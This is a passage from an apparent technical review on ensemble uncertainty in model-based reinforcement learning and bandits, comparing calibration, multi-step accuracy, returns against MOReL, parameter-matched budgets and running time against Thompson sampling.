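The ensemble was less well calibrated than either single model for one-step predictions. On the medium data, the largest gap between predicted and observed cumulative frequencies was 0.06 for the autoregressive model, 0.12 for the ordinary network and 0.23 for the ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member already predicts about the right variance, so adding the variance between members makes the total too large. In contrast, the spread of the walking-robot ensemble that Singh tested was far too small. Singh measured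 only the differences between members, whereas Benechehab and colleagues also included the noise that each member predicts.

The autoregressive model had an advantage only on short predictions. Over ten steps, it was less accurate than the ordinary network on all three datasets where both were tested, and less accurate than the ensemble on two of four. Errors over many steps may matter less here because the policy learns from one-step TD targets.

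The returns are weaker evidence than the calibration results. Benechehab and colleagues kept the agent with the highest real return during training, but real returns can't be measured offline. The 90% confidence intervals on two of the autoregressive scores were also wide, at about ±20. The paper lists published scores for MOReL, which uses an ensemble of four models and scored higher than the autoregressive model on all four datasets. MOReL's agent had an extra velocity measurement in its tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, MOReL's results make it hard to conclude from one MOPO implementation that ensembles are unnecessary.

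As with MOPO's published penalty, one network's predicted variance can stand for the model's own error here only because the hopper simulator is deterministic.

### The same budget

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one network of the same size. When Feigenbaum and colleagues matched the total number of weights in their 2026 Atari tests, dividing them among several networks still helped, but it didn't help in the image-classification tests by Abe and colleagues. The Atari agent averaged its members, so its scores don't show whether five networks measure uncertainty better than one large network with a random input. Models with the same number of weights can also require different amounts of computation.

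Hwang and Oh measured total running time in their bandit experiments. Their smaller ensembles had about the same regret as existing randomized methods and took less time, with a larger advantage in higher dimensions. They describe this as the first empirical evidence that ensembles can be a computationally efficient alternative to Thompson sampling. In a linear bandit, however, Thompson sampling can draw from an exact posterior, so the experiments compare the running time of two workable methods. A deep agent has no exact posterior to sample from, and a faster substitute for a full ensemble helps it only if the substitute's predictions still disagree where the agent's estimates are unreliable.
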